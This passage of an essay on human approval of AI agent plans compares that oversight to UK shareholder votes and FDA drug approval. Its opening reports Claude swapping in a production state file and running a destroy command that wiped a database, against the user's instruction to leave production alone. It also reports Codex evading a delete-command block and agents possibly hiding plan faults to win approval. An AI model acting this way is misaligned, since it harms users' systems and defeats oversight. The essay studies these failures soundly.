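He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that record of what already existed, Terraform started to create the whole course platform again. Grigorev saw far more new equipment than he expected and stopped the process, then asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he added that he had told Claude not to touch production and to show him the list first.

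While Claude was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it so that it could compare the two sets of equipment. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice. When some duplicates were hard to remove, Claude said it would run the destroy command, since Terraform had created the equipment and removing it through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". He found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the servers and the network.

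Grigorev saw the command's name and a reason for using it, and thought he was approving the removal of some temporary duplicates. The reason was sound as a general rule, but he did not see that the list had changed a few minutes earlier. Refusing would have done little more than slow some deletions.

Terraform normally prints what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. He also told Rootly that Claude was running with permission checks off, so he never answered a formal approval prompt. In the post he says that he did not stop the command, and in the interview he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it". A prompt showing only the destroy command might not have prevented the deletion, because he had already accepted the argument for running it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the auto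 mode classifier reads, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision, but a human approver usually reads the explanation first.

Grigorev teaches Terraform, so lack of expertise does not explain the loss. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run the command by hand, because he knows exactly what that does. To judge the command when the agent proposed it, he needed to know everything the agent had done since he last looked, but he was busy on another computer.

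Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the destroy command became dangerous only when the old state file replaced the new one. His decision to share one setup was a different kind of error, because Claude had warned him about it and he misjudged a consequence he knew of.

He also misjudged how easily he could recover. AWS made a backup every night, so he was calm when he first saw that the database was gone. He then learned that deleting the database had deleted its backups too. AWS turned out to hold a copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had a day's outage and a cloud bill about 10% higher, but he could easily have lost the database for good.

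Grigorev blames himself for the loss. He now reads every Terraform plan, runs the commands himself, and stores backups separately from the database. He does not trust rules that block particular commands, and told Rootly about a post in which OpenAI's agent Codex, barred from using the usual delete command, wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. For serious systems he recommends giving the agent no access to production, so that misreading one of its plans would be much less dangerous.

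### Shareholder votes on takeovers

When one company buys another, the buyer's managers write the proposal, and its shareholders lose money if the managers pay too much. Most countries leave the decision to the board, but between 1992 and 2010 the UK's listing rules gave the buyer's shareholders a binding vote whenever the target was large enough. They could accept or reject the deal but not change its terms, much like an approver who has only a veto.

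Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, used a rule that made some shareholder votes on acquisitions mandatory to test whether the vote protects shareholders. The regulator compared the target's assets, profits and capital with the buyer's, and the price offered with the buyer's market value. If any of these ratios was above 25%, the shareholders had to vote.

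A fixed rule matters because managers who can choose whether to hold a vote will avoid votes they expect to lose. When the American food company Kraft bid for the British confectioner Cadbury in 2010, it first planned to pay with enough new shares to require a shareholder vote under New York Stock Exchange rules. Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price, and Kraft then changed the financing and no longer needed a vote. Comparing American deals with and without votes therefore reveals little about what a vote does.

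Becht and colleagues measured each deal by the change in the buyer's share price over the three days around the announcement, minus the movement of the London market.

| Measure | Vote required | No vote |
|---|---|---|
| Deals announced | 383 | 881 |
| Average return to the buyer's shareholders | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Average return, targets worth roughly 15–35% of the buyer | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Average gain or loss per deal | +$41.2 million | −$3.9 million |
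| Total gain or loss | +$13.6 billion | −$3.0 billion |

Deals with a vote involved larger targets by definition, so the researchers also examined deals near the 25% line, where chance largely determines which side a deal falls on. Returns jumped at the line, while features such as the buyer's size and debt did not. Deals also did not cluster just below the line, as they would have if managers had been trimming them to escape the vote. The test near the line used only 174 deals, but together these checks are good evidence that the vote itself raised returns.

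Shareholders approved all 332 deals in the sample that went to a vote. These deals did better than those without a vote, which we would not expect if shareholders simply approved any deal put to them. Becht and colleagues conclude that managers anticipated the vote and proposed only deals that would pass.

Such a veto can protect people who never use it. Suppose a manager would pay 115 for a rival that shareholders think is worth 100. Without a vote, they expect to lose 15. With a vote, he knows they would reject any price above 100, so he offers 95 or gives up. They gain 5 or lose nothing, and nobody votes no. Takeover votes are the strongest evidence in favour of the veto, and they support Cameron and McCarty's point that counting vetoes does not measure their power. By the same reasoning, the 3% refusal rate for Claude Code's prompts does not prove that those prompts fail.

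The vote seems to have worked mainly by lowering the price buyers paid. The number of deals did not drop just above the line. Among deals near the line for companies listed on a stock exchange, buyers who faced a vote paid an average of 33.3% above the target's earlier share price, compared with 52.5% for buyers who did not. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on returns, because the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and across all listed targets it was small on average and reversed in the medians. Bidding contests also suggest that the vote limited what buyers paid. Managers who needed their shareholders' approval abandoned 20 deals, 16 of them after a rival offered more, and 14 of those rivals faced no such vote.

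The insurer Prudential faced this pressure in 2010 when it offered to buy the Asian life insurance business of the American company AIG. Within two days, Prudential's shares had fallen 22% relative to the market. Firms that advise shareholders on how to vote opposed the deal, and a hedge fund's public criticism forced the chief executive to lower his offer. AIG refused the lower price and the deal collapsed. Prudential's share price then recovered almost completely.

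### How far deterrence would carry over to AI plans

The returns come from the days around the announcement, before the vote and long before anyone knew how the merger had worked out. They measure the deal's judged value, meaning what investors believed it was worth. If the rival in the example had a concealed debt that made it worth 80, shareholders who thought it was worth 100 would approve the offer of 95 and lose 15. The prospect of a vote would not deter the manager from making that offer.

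The British shareholders also had more than a veto. The regulator had to approve a document explaining the deal to them, a bank vouched for the calculations, and professional advisers studied the larger deals. Some of the higher returns may come from this extra information, since managers may choose a deal more carefully if they have to explain it in detail, and investors may react better to a deal they understand.

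Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, attribute the deterrent effect partly to the vote being triggered automatically. Managers and their bankers could also predict the result, and a defeat would have been a humiliating loss of confidence. Claude Code has few of these deterrents. The user decides whether to ask for a plan and often turns off permission checks. Refusing a plan has no consequence for the agent in the session, because it can write another in seconds.

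Refusals may still influence the agent's developer. If customers reject 39% of plans, the developer has a reason to improve them. It could also train the agent to avoid refusals, which would give the agent something like a manager's reason for caution. But an agent can avoid refusals by making better plans or by making their faults harder to see, as the experiments on training for approval showed. Managers are also tempted to hide faults, but the law punishes those who mislead their shareholders.

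The UK has since stopped requiring most of these votes. Manifest's *FCA overhauls listing rules in final reforms* (2024) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority ended the requirement for significant transactions on 29 July 2024 but kept it for some events, such as reverse takeovers, where the target is as large as the buyer or takes control of it. The FCA's *PS24/6* (2024) explains that the regulator wanted a simpler regime that relies more on disclosure and attracts more companies. Brunel Pension Partnership's *Response to FCA on Listings* (2023) had objected that dropping the vote would expose shareholders to losses.

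A shareholder vote can matter even if it always passes. If Becht and colleagues are right, British buyers should now pay more for large targets. *Should Shareholders Have a Say on Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2021), an earlier comparison by the same researchers, suggests that American shareholders, who have no such vote, would lose less on acquisitions if they had one.

### Medicines after approval

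In the United States, a drug company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. The FDA is a far better informed approver than the head of operations, because its specialists examine the results of clinical trials and can demand more. Even so, it often learns of serious risks only after approval.

About a third of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, according to a systematic review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The most common action was a new black box warning, the strongest warning a drug's label can carry. The review also cites an older study that estimated a 20% chance that a drug would receive such a warning or leave the market for safety reasons within 25 years. In that study, half of all new black box warnings came within seven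 years of a drug's introduction.

Even an expert and honest review would miss many of these risks, because trials are too small and too short. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of producing no cases, but once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure. If the trial produced no cases, a more careful reading of it would not have revealed the risk, even though no one concealed anything.

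The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence and require further trials to confirm the benefit, a process called accelerated approval. The systematic review reports that drugs approved through accelerated pathways are 3.5 times more likely to receive a black box warning later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and half of the first actions came within 2.2 years. Most of these actions added warnings to the label. The figure of a third counts a narrower category, so the two figures are not comparable.

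The FDA may have been right to approve a drug that later needed a warning. Patients may still be better off with the drug than without it, especially if doctors can use the warning to keep it from the people it would harm. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 11 had left the market, but only 2 for safety reasons. The FDA may therefore have been right that most of these drugs were better than no drug, while misjudging their risks.

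### What follow-up adds to the first decision

The FDA approves drugs knowing that it still has more to learn about them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the agency approved 110 new drugs and biological products from 2009 to 2012 and attached at least one requirement for further study to 97 of them. These obligations were often modest. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, which covers the same 110 products, found that 37, including the widely prescribed blood thinner apixaban, carried no requirement or commitment to run new clinical studies.

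Follow-up lets the FDA narrow an approval by adding a warning, or withdraw it. It also lets researchers count how many of the drugs approved in a given period later had problems, and the equivalent figure is missing for coding agents. The count is a minimum, because it omits harms that nobody connected to the drug.

As with a drug application, the drafter of an AI plan has usually studied it longer than the approver, and some of the plan's consequences appear only in use. A head of operations can therefore expect even a plan she has read carefully to have effects that neither she nor the drafter foresaw.

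Every patient takes the same drug, so the FDA can learn from the first thousand cases and protect the next million. A firm moves its customer records once, and by the time it notices that marketing consents are missing, there may be no later move to which it can apply the lesson. A supplier of AI agents is better placed to learn because it sees many similar plans. It could follow up a random sample of approved plans, including those that nobody had flagged. Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions is a first step towards this. However, each firm would have to agree to share what happened, and customers whose records went missing might never tell the firm.

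A drug review also takes months, and the FDA can ask for another trial. By contrast, an approver under approval-only oversight has only the text of the plan and often reads it in the middle of other work. Withdrawing a drug spares future patients but does not help those it has already hurt. Similarly, much of the harm from a bad database move happens at once, so later monitoring would mostly help firms that have yet to make the same move.

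The head of operations could still attach conditions to her approval, as the FDA does. She could approve the move only if someone counts the records and the marketing consents before the supplier deletes the old account, and again after six months. To set that condition, she would have to think of the consents herself or ask for a comparison of everything the old system stores, which would find them even if she didn't name them.
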